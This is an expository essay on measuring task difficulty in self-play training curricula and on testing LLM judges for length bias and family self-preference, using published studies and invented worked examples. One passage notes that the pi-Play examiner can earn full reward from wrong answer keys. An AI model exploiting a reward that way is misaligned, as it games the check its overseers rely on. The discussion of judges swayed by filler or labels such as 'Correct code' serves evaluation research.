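In *π-Play*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied a system in which an "examiner" model uses a search engine to write factual questions and a "student" model searches for the answers. They drew 2,000 questions from the examiner at each of three points in training and gave all three sets to three fixed solvers. The table shows the solvers' accuracy.

| Questions from | Base model | Student from step 50 | Student from step 100 |
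|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner at step 50 | 27.5% | 57.1% | 58.4% |
| Examiner at step 100 | 27.0% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Examiner at step 150 | 22.9% | 45.1% | 53.3% |

Between the first set and the last, accuracy fell by 4.6 points for the base model, 12.0 for the step-50 student and 5.1 for the step-100 student. With one attempt per question, each fall has a margin of error of about 3 points either way, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The size of the increase in difficulty is much less clear, because the step-50 student's accuracy fell more than twice as far as either of the others'.

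Familiarity with its examiner's questions may explain part of the step-50 student's fall, as with R-Zero's round-1 Solver. The student beat the base model by 29.6 points on questions from the examiner it had trained with but by only 22.2 points on the last set, so the base model's smaller fall is a safer measure of how much harder the questions became. This explanation fits the step-100 student less well, because its lead was 30 to 31 points on all three sets, including the one from an examiner it had not trained with.

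All three solvers come from one base model, so they may have the same weaknesses. The examiner also supplies the answer key, and its reward is highest when exactly one of the student's attempts matches that key. The examiner therefore gets the full reward for a wrong key that the student matches once by chance, so the later sets may contain more wrong keys as well as harder questions.

Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, avoided most of the answer-key problem by studying Absolute Zero, the self-play system that checks answers by running code. They sampled 800 questions evenly from different points in training. The task in each was to predict a program's output, given its code and an input. The seven-billion-parameter base and trained models each answered every question eight times. Success rates were lower on later questions, and responses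 were longer, especially from the trained model.

Chae and colleagues plot the solve rates at every 25th training step but don't give a figure for the overall fall, and the 800 questions are spread over many training steps, so there are few for each. The evidence therefore supports the direction of the change better than its size. The two solvers are again closely related, and the study covers only one of Absolute Zero's three kinds of task. The later questions may also just take more steps to solve, without needing better reasoning.

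### Difficulty depends on the solver and the attempt budget

Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *MagicBeanStalk*, sorted maths problems by whether a model solved them in none, some or all of eight attempts. To see how much the sorting depends on the model, they took 15,470 problems that GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, had not solved on every attempt and gave them to gpt-oss-120b, a larger one. Both models had a limit of 32K tokens (roughly 32,000 word fragments) per response. Changing the solver moved 32.3% of the problems into a different group.

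They then kept gpt-oss-120b and raised the limit from 16K to 64K tokens. On the same subset of 15,470 problems, the share that it never solved fell from 33.1% to 10.6%, which cut the number of "hard" problems from about 5,100 to about 1,600. An attempt that runs out of tokens shows only that the solver did not finish within the limit.

Both results apply only to the subset, which excludes every problem that GPT-5-nano always solved, and not to the full collection of about 78,000 problems. This exclusion also affects the 32.3%, because every problem in the subset that gpt-oss-120b always solves counts as a change of group.

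Some of the 32.3% is also due to chance, because a model's results can vary from one set of eight attempts to another. In a separate test, Lu and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b eight new attempts at each of about 1,250 problems that it had failed eight times out of eight. It solved 9.5% of them at least once. Chance is a much weaker explanation for the effect of the token limit, since it is as likely to favour the shorter limit as the longer one.

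Researchers who make a claim about difficulty therefore have to name the tasks, the solver and its attempt budget. A fixed limit on solution length can make tasks appear to get harder when they haven't, because rewriting tends to make tasks longer, longer tasks often need longer solutions, and the limit then cuts off more attempts in each round.

Sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, also affects the measured success rate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against lowering it to get steadier scores. On a simple true-or-false question, a model that is right 60% of the time at its normal temperature would always be right at temperature zero, and one that is right 40% of the time would always be wrong.

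### How many tasks and how many attempts

Eight attempts give a poor estimate of the solve rate on a single task. If the true rate is *p*, the standard error is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/8)

which is about 18 points at *p* = 0.5. Four successes out of eight are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 16% to 84%. A task with a true rate of 20% will produce no successes at all 17% of the time. Nobody should rank individual tasks on this evidence, but the average over hundreds of tasks is much more precise.

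Miller splits the variance of that average into two parts. With *n* tasks and *K* attempts at each,

variance of the mean = (*V* + *W*/*K*)/*n*

where *V* is the variance of the true solve rates between tasks and *W* is the average variance of a single attempt at a given task. If true solve rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, *V* is 1/12 and *W* is 1/6. A team that can afford 3,200 attempts then has these options:

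| Tasks | Attempts per task | Standard error of the mean solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32 | 3.0 points |
| 400 | 8 | 1.6 points |
| 3,200 | 1 | 0.9 points |

More attempts per task reduce only the second part of the variance, while more tasks reduce both parts. A fixed total number of attempts is therefore better spread over more tasks, although each new task needs writing and auditing.

Pairing each rewrite with its seed makes the comparison more precise. The team subtracts each rewrite's solve rate from its seed's. The standard error of the mean difference is the standard deviation of these differences divided by √*n*, where *n* is the number of pairs. With 400 tasks in each set and eight attempts per task, an unpaired comparison has a standard error of about 2.3 points. If hard seeds tend to produce hard rewrites, with a correlation of 0.5 between their solve rates, pairing reduces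 the standard error to 1.6 points and narrows the 95% interval from about ±4.5 points to ±3.2.

Pairing also makes extra attempts more useful. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models on the same questions and found that randomness in their answers usually contributed more noise than the choice of questions. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that pairing and averaging over repeated attempts together reduce the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. A seed and its rewrite are different questions, so the gain may be smaller here. A pilot with 50 pairs would show whether more attempts are worth running.

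Several rewrites of the same seed aren't independent evidence. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on a reading-comprehension benchmark with many questions per passage. The simplest remedy is to average the gaps for each seed and treat each average as one observation.

### Putting rounds on one scale

A reference solver that manages 62% on the seeds may manage only 3% by the tenth round, and the team will then need a stronger one. Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for exams, makes it possible to change solvers and still compare the tasks. Its two-parameter version is

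P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

- θ (theta) is the solver's ability.
- *b* is the task's difficulty, on the same scale as ability. When θ equals *b*, the solver succeeds half the time.
- *a* is the task's discrimination, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability.
- exp is the exponential function.

If *a* = 1, a solver one unit above the task's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and a solver one unit below it succeeds 27% of the time. If *a* = 3, these figures become 95% and 5%. When *a* is close to zero, strong solvers do barely better than weak ones. The task is then worth checking, because it may have a wrong answer key or an ambiguous question.

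A program estimates all these values together by finding those that best fit the solvers' successes and failures. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, did this for 1,000 models and the 14,042 multiple-choice questions of MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. When they estimated difficulty separately from two random halves of the models, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.99. But the 1,000 models came from only 50 combinations of model family and size, so closely related models appeared in both halves.

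Few teams have 1,000 solvers. Running one solver repeatedly reduces noise but doesn't add independent respondents, as Takayama and Shimizu (2026) point out in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*. With only a few solvers, a team can set *a* to 1 for every task and estimate the average difficulty of each round, without trying to estimate each task's difficulty precisely.

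Only the gap between ability θ and difficulty *b* affects the prediction, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. The analyst therefore has to fix the zero point, for example by setting the average difficulty to zero. Setting it to zero separately for each round would hide any increase in average difficulty between rounds.

Shared tasks solve this problem. Suppose, in another invented case, that a team includes the same 50 seeds in every round. Their average difficulty is 0.2 when the team analyses round 1, but −0.9 when it analyses round 3 with stronger solvers. The seeds haven't changed, so the team adds 1.1 to every round-3 ability and difficulty. New tasks with an average of 0.1 on the round-3 scale therefore have an average of 1.2 on the round-1 scale. (This assumes that one unit means the same in both analyses. A full procedure would check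 that too.)

The team must keep the shared tasks out of training. A solver trained on them will solve them unusually often, and the correction will then make all the new tasks look harder than they are.

Testing the same solvers on tasks from different rounds can also put those rounds on one difficulty scale. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) has the same models answer every set of questions and uses their results to align the scales. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, uses a related method to put whole benchmarks and models from different years on one scale.

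### Using several unrelated solvers

A panel of solvers helps to show whether tasks are harder in general or only for one model, but three versions of the same model are much less useful for this than three unrelated models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models are more likely to give the same wrong answer if they share a developer or an underlying architecture. *LLM Complexity* (2026) compared how models rank maths problems by difficulty. Two Nemotron models had a rank correlation of 0.68 with each other, but the smaller one's correlation with each of two gpt-oss models was only about 0.42.

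In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) define a problem's difficulty as the share of an eight-model panel that gets it wrong. When they study one of the eight models, they calculate difficulty from the other seven so that its own mistakes don't count. Their measure agrees only moderately with difficulty labels derived from people.

With a large, varied panel, one model family's blind spots may have little effect. Using 30 models, *RankLLM* (2026) found 246 questions out of 35,550 that got more than 90% of their difficulty score from one family's failures, and none of them were among the 1,000 hardest. In a panel of three, however, each model's results make up a third of the average, so one model's blind spot matters more.

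Blind spots matter most when a system selects tasks because a particular model fails them. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a filter meant to remove multiple-choice legal questions that a model could answer from the options alone. The filter ran until Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 20.4% with the question hidden, but GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5% on the same items. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that such filtering lowered scores most for models related to the filtering model. The filtering also tended to keep examples whose labels people disagreed about.

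Difficulty carries over to other models better when several models are used to select the questions. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) used a pool of seven models to choose hard questions about Taiwan. Qwen3.8-27B, which was not in the pool, scored 72.0% on the full set and 59.0% on the selected questions. This 13-point drop was about what the benchmark's own tests with held-out models had predicted.

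A solver that helped generate or filter the tasks should not be on the panel that measures their difficulty. If a team has to report that solver's results, it should at least use fresh attempts, because some of the failures used to select tasks were bad luck that won't repeat.

### A case with three solvers

Suppose the invented team finishes its audit and has 300 pairs in which both the seed and the rewrite are sound. It runs three solvers from unrelated families, eight times on each task. Solver A is the original reference solver. (All the numbers are invented.)

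| Invented result | Solver A | Solver B | Solver C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve rate on seeds | 65% | 58% | 81% |
| Solve rate on rewrites | 51% | 46% | 80% |
| Fall, in points | 14 | 12 | 1 |
| 95% interval for the fall | 10 to 18 | 8 to 16 | −2 to 4 |

The team had promised to count its claim as false if the whole interval for the fall lay below 5 points. By that test, the claim holds for A, the solver the team named, and for B, but it is false for C. Reporting only the average fall of 9 points would hide this difference, so the team should report each solver separately.

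C is the strongest solver, and it may lose fewer points because its ability is further above the tasks' difficulty. IRT offers a rough check. In the formula, *a*(θ − *b*) equals the log-odds of success, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so an equal rise in difficulty should lower every solver's log-odds by about the same amount. The log-odds fell by 0.58 for A and 0.48 for B, but only 0.06 for C. If C's had fallen by 0.53, the average for A and B, its success rate would have dropped from 81% to about 72%.

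This calculation treats all the tasks as equally difficult. If C found most of the seeds very easy, its expected fall would be smaller. The team therefore counts the pairs in which C solved both tasks on all eight attempts, and finds only 90. C's success rate could have fallen in the other 210 pairs, so C's strength probably isn't the whole explanation.

The team then notices that C, unlike A and B, can run Python programs, so it turns this tool off and runs C again. C now solves 70% of the seeds and 59% of the rewrites, a fall of 11 points. The rewrites seem to have added mostly calculation, as in the earlier task of summing the cubes of all 24 divisors of 360. The team can say that its rewrites are harder for these three models when they work without code, but not that they are harder for models in general.

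By the same check on π-Play's results, log-odds fell by 0.24 for the base model, 0.48 for the step-50 student and 0.21 for the step-100 student. So the step-50 student's starting percentage alone doesn't explain its unusually large fall.

### Where solve rates stop working

A solve rate can't distinguish between tasks that a solver always solves, or between tasks that it never solves. Such tasks are common. When Lu and colleagues ran gpt-oss-120b eight times on each of their 78,000 problems, it solved about 82% of them every time and never solved 6.3%. A rewrite could be much harder than its seed and still have the same solve rate if the solver always solves both or never solves either.

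The panel should therefore include weaker and stronger models, so that every round has at least one solver with a middling success rate. The team should report how many pairs are at the top or bottom of the success-rate range for each solver. Deleting those pairs afterwards would bias the comparison, because some are there by luck.

Other tasks have no answer to check, and a curriculum can move toward them as training proceeds. *SCOPE* (2026), a self-play system for open-ended tasks, gives an example based on a document about the sinking of the cargo ship El Faro. An early generator produced a question about which hurricane was nearby and how many of the crew died. A later one produced a question about whether the loss was better understood as an unavoidable accident or a preventable failure. Answers to the first question can be checked against the document, but the second has no single correct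 answer, so it has no solve rate.

*J-Zero* (2026) uses an LLM judge for such tasks. The judge scores several responses from the solver, and the generator gets a higher reward when the average score is low. The system then trains the solver on tasks whose scores vary widely. A low average may mean the task is hard, but it may also mean the judge marks down a certain style or fails to recognise a good answer. Keeping the solver fixed doesn't remove that uncertainty, because the scores also depend on the judge.

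## Testing whether an LLM judge rates difficulty or surface features

An LLM judge takes less compute than running solvers, and for tasks without an answer key it may be the only measure of difficulty a team has. The most direct way to test a judge is to have it rate tasks of known difficulty and see how often it is right.

### Accuracy against known difficulty

In *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments*, Tabib and Deedar (2025) had GPT-4o label 1,825 programming problems from LeetCode as easy, medium or hard. Its labels matched LeetCode's for only 37.75% of the problems. Its average accuracy across the three classes was 31.5%, slightly worse than random guessing. LightGBM, a standard method that combines many small decision trees, reached 86% using each problem's text and some numeric features.

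Those numbers gave LightGBM a large advantage. They included the acceptance rate, the share of submitted solutions that pass, so LightGBM was partly predicting difficulty from a measurement of difficulty. They also included the maximum input size, which can decide whether a simple program is fast enough. GPT-4o saw only the descriptions, and Tabib and Deedar had removed or paraphrased such figures in them. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o, so the 37.75% is weak evidence about current judges.

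The pattern of GPT-4o's errors is more relevant to curricula. It labeled 321 of the 385 hard problems easy and only 21 hard. Tabib and Deedar then told it to write 385 new hard problems and label those too. It labeled 384 medium and one hard. Nobody measured how hard the new problems were, so "medium" may be right. But if a curriculum replaced real hard problems with generated ones, this judge's labels would show a rise in difficulty even if the generated problems were easier.

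Newer judges do better, but still not well. For *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) had 12 models rate the difficulty of 201 questions from the US licensing exam for doctors and 158 from the one for physician assistants. They then compared the ratings, which ran from 0 to 100, with examinees' results. Claude Opus 5 did best, with rank correlations of 0.44 on the doctors' exam and 0.49 on the physician assistants' exam. The weakest models had correlations of 0.10 and 0.02. A judge with a correlation of 0.44 puts two randomly chosen questions in the right order roughly 65% of the time, while guessing would get 50%.

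The judges also tended to underestimate difficulty. The ratings were percentiles, so they should have averaged about 50, but Opus 5's averaged 25 on the doctors' exam and 20 on the other. A model that finds a question easy may be bad at estimating how many people get it wrong.

Xiong and colleagues then gave all 12 judges a rubric describing what distinguished five levels of difficulty, which Opus 5 had written after seeing several hundred other questions with their true difficulty. The judges used more of the scale, and most of them got better at placing questions in the right broad level. But the rank correlations fell for all five commercial models on both exams, including Opus 5. So a judge whose scores spread out under a more detailed prompt has not necessarily become better at ordering tasks. The wider spread can also increase the gap between two rounds' scores without any change in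 the tasks.

Comparing tasks in pairs didn't solve the problem either. Seven open-weight models judged which question was harder in 1,200 pairs from each exam, and the best model was right about 63% of the time. Each model judged every pair in both orders. The best model picked the same question both times for 83% of the pairs on one exam and 85% on the other. The rubric had mixed effects on accuracy and made choices less consistent in 11 of the 14 combinations of model and exam.

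Judges can be much more sensitive to order than this. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang et al., 2026) found that four judges of news summaries, when required to pick a winner, reversed their verdict on 24% to 53% of pairs when the order changed. Allowing the answer "equal" and having the judge consider each criterion separately reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44–65%. A team that compares seeds with rewrites in pairs should run both orders and report how often the verdict changes.

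Labels that a generator attaches to its own tasks deserve even less trust. In *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty* (An and Wang, 2026), two models wrote multiple-choice questions for data science classes in sets of two easy, two medium and two hard. The "hard" questions were longer and contained more digits, but across the 311 questions that students answered, the labels had a correlation of only 0.06 with the share of wrong answers. This result doesn't support the labels, though the test was weak because about 70% of the questions drew no wrong answers, and no label could have separated those.

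A judge that is wrong about many individual tasks can still be useful for comparing averages if its errors are random, because they mostly cancel out over 400 tasks. Errors that depend on length bias the comparison, because nearly every rewrite is longer than its seed.

### Why longer text scores higher

When Zarei and colleagues let four models write summaries freely, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner. The winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. When every summary had the same length budget, the longer one won 57%. The longer summaries may have deserved some of their original advantage, since a longer summary can cover more of the article.

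LLM judges don't seem to reward length alone. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tripled the length of GPT-4's answers without adding information, by pasting each one three times. The tripled answers won less than half of their comparisons with the originals. Long answers full of loosely related material also lost. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. Hu and colleagues conclude that longer answers score higher mainly because they contain more information.

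A judge's preference for more informative answers would be harmless if the information were always correct and relevant. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) studied judges that compare answers to questions about images. GPT-4o agreed with people 59 percentage points more often when they had chosen the more informative answer than when they had chosen the less informative one. The gap was still about 45 points after the researchers equalised the answers' lengths, so controlling for length leaves much of this bias in place.

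These experiments tested judges of answers, and a judge of tasks may behave differently. But the counterpart of an answer's information is probably a task's conditions, data and steps, which Evol-Instruct's deepening prompts add. A judge that rates a task as harder for each added condition will overrate rewrites like the earlier one about the prime divisors of 360, whose extra conditions made it easier.

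Some studies have found only weak length effects. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured a verbosity bias below 0.011 for all 21 judges it tested on MT-Bench, a set of conversations, but warns against generalising from one prompt and one way of measuring length. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues studied something closer to difficulty by having 12 models answer questions and then rate the effort involved from 1 to 10. The ratings correlated with question length at no more than 0.29 and still predicted wrong answers after controlling for length.

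One possible reason for the better result is that the models had attempted the questions before rating them, whereas Evol-Instruct's judge only read them. A team could ask its judge to attempt each task before rating it, although the rating might then reflect what is hard for that particular model. Length bias varies enough between judges and prompts that a team has to test its own judge and prompt.

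### Padding a task with irrelevant words

The padding test makes a task longer without making it harder:

1. Add context that has no bearing on the answer. The seed about the divisors of 360 could begin with a few sentences about a teacher preparing a worksheet.
2. Have a reviewer confirm that the question and its answer are the same as before.
3. Run the reference solver on both versions. If it solves the padded version less often, the padding has made the task harder for that solver, and a higher score may be justified.
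4. Have the judge score both versions in separate calls, with the same prompt and in random order.
5. Average the change in score over all the tasks.

How much added length affects an LLM judge's ratings depends on the judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) added the same harmless text to answers and found a verbosity bias of 0.547 for a small Qwen model, compared with about 0.13 for the stronger MiniMax models. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three judges preferred answers expanded with filler (bias scores of 0.24 to 0.44), but Claude slightly preferred the shorter versions (−0.12).

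A judge that penalises obvious filler can pass this test and still overrate text that looks substantial. The team should therefore use at least two kinds of padding, such as a background story and technical-looking detail that the solution never uses.

Experiments on code judges show that the amount of padding also matters. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) had models decide whether programs were correct, then inserted "dummy" functions that the programs never called. Adding one dummy function had no consistent effect across models and programming languages. Moon and colleagues then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on Python programs with more dummy functions.

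| Dummy functions added | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7% | 36.5% |
| 1 | 81.6% | 43.2% |
| 2 | 82.8% | 39.7% |
| 4 | 85.0% | 50.3% |
| 8 | 89.3% | 53.4% |

Adding eight dummy functions made the programs five to six times as long, and the judge accepted more than half of the incorrect ones. A team whose rewrites add 80 words could easily miss a similar effect if it tests the judge with only 20 words of padding. Moon and colleagues caution that the functions made the programs look more complex as well as longer, so the experiment can't separate the effects of length and apparent complexity. These judges were also rating correctness rather than difficulty.

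The team can test other surface features the same way. When Moon and colleagues put the comment "Correct code" at the top of incorrect Python programs, GPT-4o accepted 49% of them, compared with 37% without the comment. A generator prompted to write hard tasks might similarly include words such as "challenging" or "advanced". The team can delete these words, or replace mathematical notation with plain English, and have the judge score the tasks again.

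A judge that gives every task a 6 would pass all of these tests, so the team also needs pairs of tasks that differ in difficulty but not in length. Replacing 360 with 1,022,117 in the divisor question makes it much harder to solve by hand, because the solver has to discover that the number is the product of two primes, 1,009 and 1,013, and therefore has 4 divisors. A useful judge of difficulty for people working by hand should score this version higher.

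### Compressing a task without changing the problem

The opposite test is compression, in which an editor shortens each rewrite as far as possible while keeping every condition that affects the answer. Two reviewers check that the short and long versions are the same problem, and the reference solver attempts both. If the solve rate stays the same but the judge's score falls, the judge was giving credit for the wording.

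This test uses the curriculum's own tasks, so it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of filler. But shortening a problem can make it ambiguous or remove a helpful explanation. A fall in the solve rate would reveal some of these cases, and the reviewers should catch others.

A model can do the editing, but a program should count the words. Zarei and colleagues asked four models for summaries of a given length, and between 7% and 60% of the first drafts came within 10% of the target, depending on the model. They then had a program count the words and send the model the difference from the target, repeating this until the summary fit. This worked for all but 4 of the 800 summaries.

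### Regressing the score on length and difficulty

If a team has already measured solve rates, it can look for length bias without editing any tasks. It fits this equation to its scores:

judge's score = β₀ + β₁ × length + β₂ × measured difficulty + error

Measured difficulty can be 1 minus the average solve rate of a panel of solvers. β₁ is the number of points the judge adds for each extra word when tasks are equally hard for the panel. If the judge rates difficulty, β₁ should be close to zero and β₂ should be clearly positive. The standard errors should treat each seed and its rewrite as one cluster, because the two are related.

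A team with several judges needs a separate length term for each one. Otherwise the effects of a judge that rewards filler and one that penalises it could cancel out. *Play Favorites* (2025) used separate terms, with human scores as the reference, and found that its judges' scores rose with length.

An LLM judge's scores can correlate with length simply because better answers, or harder tasks, tend to be longer. A test that doesn't control for quality or difficulty can therefore find length bias where there is none. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026), models answered 24 open-ended exam questions, then marked all the answers using a rubric. Among answers to the same question, length and marks had correlations of 0.60 to 0.74, which suggests strong length bias, but wordier models did not get higher marks than the others.

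Noisy measurements of difficulty cause a milder form of the same problem. With eight attempts per task and solve rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, about a fifth of the variation in measured solve rates is chance. If harder tasks are also longer, β₁ will include some of the effect of real difficulty that the measurements missed, and the length bias will look larger than it is. More attempts per task reduce this error.

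### Why consistent ratings can still be biased

Getting nearly the same scores from a judge each time can be weak evidence that the judge is sound, though teams often cite it. Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, shows this by splitting the variation in scores by source.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) explains the method using simulated data, in which three models rate 120 short texts by English learners on a scale from 0 to 5. Each model rates every text five times with each of four wordings of the same prompt, for a total of 7,200 ratings. A team could use the same design with tasks in place of texts.

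| Source of variation (simulated) | Share | What it would mean for tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 67.5% | Some tasks score higher than others whoever rates them |
| Model | 4.8% | Some judges are more generous |
| Prompt | 3.3% | Some wordings produce higher scores |
| Text and model together | 9.5% | Judges disagree about which tasks are harder |
| Text and prompt together | 3.2% | Wordings change the order of the tasks |
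| Other combinations | 5.0% | Mostly changes in order specific to one judge with one wording |
| Run, plus unexplained variation | 6.7% | The same judge and prompt give different scores on repeats |

For a single rating, the generalizability coefficient is the text's share divided by the sum of that share and everything that can change the order of the texts:

67.5 / (67.5 + 9.5 + 3.2 + 4.5 + 6.7) = 0.74

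(The 4.5 is the part of "other combinations" that affects the order.) The usual check, which repeats one prompt with one model, gave a higher reliability of about 0.93 because repeated runs can't reveal disagreements between models or prompts. Averaging five runs raises the coefficient only to 0.78, whereas averaging four ratings, from two models with two prompts each, raises it to 0.88.

A high coefficient doesn't rule out length bias. Kishore built a preference for longer texts into all the simulated models, so a long text scored too high with every model, prompt and run, and the method counted the excess as a real difference between texts. The coefficient was 0.93 with all three models and four prompts. The average model score also correlated at 0.88 with the average human score, partly because people gave longer texts somewhat higher scores too.

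Kishore found the bias by subtracting the human score from the model score for each text and regressing the difference on length. The models added 0.23 points for each standard deviation of length, which was 9.5 words. The data are simulated, so this figure is not an estimate of length bias in real judges. The example shows that a judge can pass the usual tests of reliability and agreement while rewarding length.

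The shares in the table are simulated too, and real ones can be very different. When Lin's judges marked answers with a full rubric, the answer accounted for 95.6% of the variation and the choice of judge for only 0.2%. On a subset of the questions, reliability stayed at about 0.88 when Lin removed the marking criteria but kept the official answer, and fell to 0.63 when Lin removed both. A difficulty judge that sees only the question also has no official answer, so a team's judges may not agree as well as Lin's did.

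### When harder tasks need more words

Adjusting the judge's score for task length can remove some of the difficulty the score is meant to measure, because hard tasks may need to be longer. For example, a problem with five interacting conditions takes more words to state than a problem with one, and the extra conditions may also make it harder.

In *Too long; didn't solve*, Cabrera, Saxton-Knight and D'Arcy (2026) tested five models on 607 new maths problems written by experts. Longer problems had higher failure rates, with a rank correlation of 0.28. They estimated that the failure rate is about 10 percentage points higher for a 140-word problem than for a 60-word one, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 16. They describe this as an association and don't claim that length causes the failures. The experts also designed the problems to defeat leading models, so the pattern may not hold for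 ordinary problems. In the medical exams, by contrast, none of the rubrics that Opus 5 wrote treated question length as a major source of difficulty.

Length can be a weak clue to difficulty in problems that people write. It is a much worse clue in an automated curriculum, where the generator may add words only because its prompt tells it to add something. A judge that has learned to associate length with difficulty could therefore do reasonably well on human-written problems and still overrate the difficulty of the generator's rewrites.

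The objection is a good reason not to adjust for length alone. If a team regresses its scores on round and length, without a measure of difficulty, the length term will include the effect of any difficulty that came with the extra words. Padding avoids this because it changes the length but not the mathematics. Compression also helps, because any words that an editor can remove without changing the problem or the solve rate didn't add to the difficulty.

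### Padding the invented seeds

The invented team adds 80 irrelevant words to each of its 400 seeds, which brings them to the same average length as the rewrites. (All the numbers are invented.) The reference solver's accuracy barely changes, but the mean judge score rises from 4.8 to 5.7. The rewrites scored 6.9, so irrelevant words can produce 0.9 points (43%) of the 2.1-point rise. The padded seeds still score 1.2 points below the rewrites, so length alone probably doesn't explain the whole rise.

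Subtracting 0.9 from 2.1 assumes that 80 irrelevant words affect the score as much as the 80 words the generator added. If the judge gives filler less weight, the true length effect is larger than 0.9. The subtraction also assumes that extra words add the same number of points to a rewrite as to a seed. The team can test this by compressing the rewrites to 60 words. Some real rewrites couldn't be cut that far without changing the task, but suppose that all of these can.

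| Invented mean judge score | About 60 words | About 140 words |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Rewrites | 5.4 | 6.9 |

The extra words add 0.9 points to the seeds' scores but 1.5 to the rewrites' scores, so the assumption that length affects both equally fails. The rewrites score 1.2 points higher than the seeds when both are long, but only 0.6 higher when both are short. The team should report both figures, since neither length is the correct one for the comparison.

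The score gap that remains after removing the length effect may not reflect difficulty. To check, the team sorts the 300 pairs that passed its audit by how far solver A's success rate fell from seed to rewrite. The rewrites outscore the padded seeds by 1.3 points in the third with the largest falls and by 1.1 points in the third with the smallest. Eight attempts per task make the sorting imprecise, which could hide part of a real relationship, but the two figures should be much further apart if the judge were responding mainly to difficulty for solver A. Nearly every rewrite seems to gain about a point, however much harder it is than its seed. That point could come from the extra conditions and steps, or from a writing style that the judge favours because the generator belongs to the same model family.

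## Testing whether a judge favours its own model family

The invented team's generator and judge come from the same model family. If the judge favours its family's text, it will inflate the scores of the rewrites but not the seeds, so scores will rise even if the tasks are no harder. This tendency is called self-preference when a judge scores its own text and family preference when it scores text from a related model.

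A judge that scores its own family's text higher isn't necessarily biased, because the text may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B 52.3% of the time, while a panel of three unrelated models preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time. Compared with the panel, Qwen if anything slightly underrated its own answers. Comparing Qwen only with the Llama model, which preferred Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time, would suggest that Qwen had a small bias towards its own answers.

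The same problem applies to difficulty. If the generator's rewrites really are harder than another model's, a fair judge from the generator's family should rate them as harder.

### Separating preference from quality

Chen and colleagues' remedy is to subtract an independent "gold" judgement from the judge's own. By this measure, the bias was 41.7 percentage points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model they tested and 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter one. The gold judgement came from GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, so its accuracy depends on theirs. It agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 pairs, but given the win rates, chance alone would have produced agreement on about 54. The gold judgement is therefore probably accurate enough to detect a bias of 40 points, but probably not a bias of 2 points.

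A judge that can't solve a maths problem often can't tell which of two answers is right, so it will sometimes pick its own wrong answer by chance. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that harmful self-preference persisted particularly on tasks where the judge did badly, which is when one would expect such guessing.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, measured the guessing with a proxy. When a judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer, they recorded the probability that the judge voted for its own. They then had the same judge vote again with its answer replaced by another model's, also worse than the reference. On a set of maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B voted for its own wrong answers with a probability of 33% and for other models' wrong answers with a probability of about 38%, so it judged poorly but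 showed no sign of self-preference. For Qwen2.5-72B, the figures were 54% for its own wrong answers and 34% for other models', although there were only 20 such problems.

Across all of Roytburg and colleagues' experiments, the proxy accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the older method had measured, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. One weakness of the method is that two wrong answers can differ in how persuasive they are, but the results were similar when the researchers used only proxies that gave the same wrong answer as the judge.

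The invented team could adapt this method by matching each of its rewrites with one from another model family that has the same solve rate on a panel of solvers. If the judge still scores its own family's rewrite higher, difficulty for those solvers doesn't explain the higher score. The matched rewrites must come from outside the judge's family, or the comparison will hide some of the preference it is meant to detect.

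Another approach is to keep the answer fixed and change the judge. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers without knowing which model wrote them. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges placed it. The difference was 2.94 positions for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B. The Qwen model ranked its own answers above only 18.8% of the other models' answers, so a simple count of wins would not have revealed its bias.

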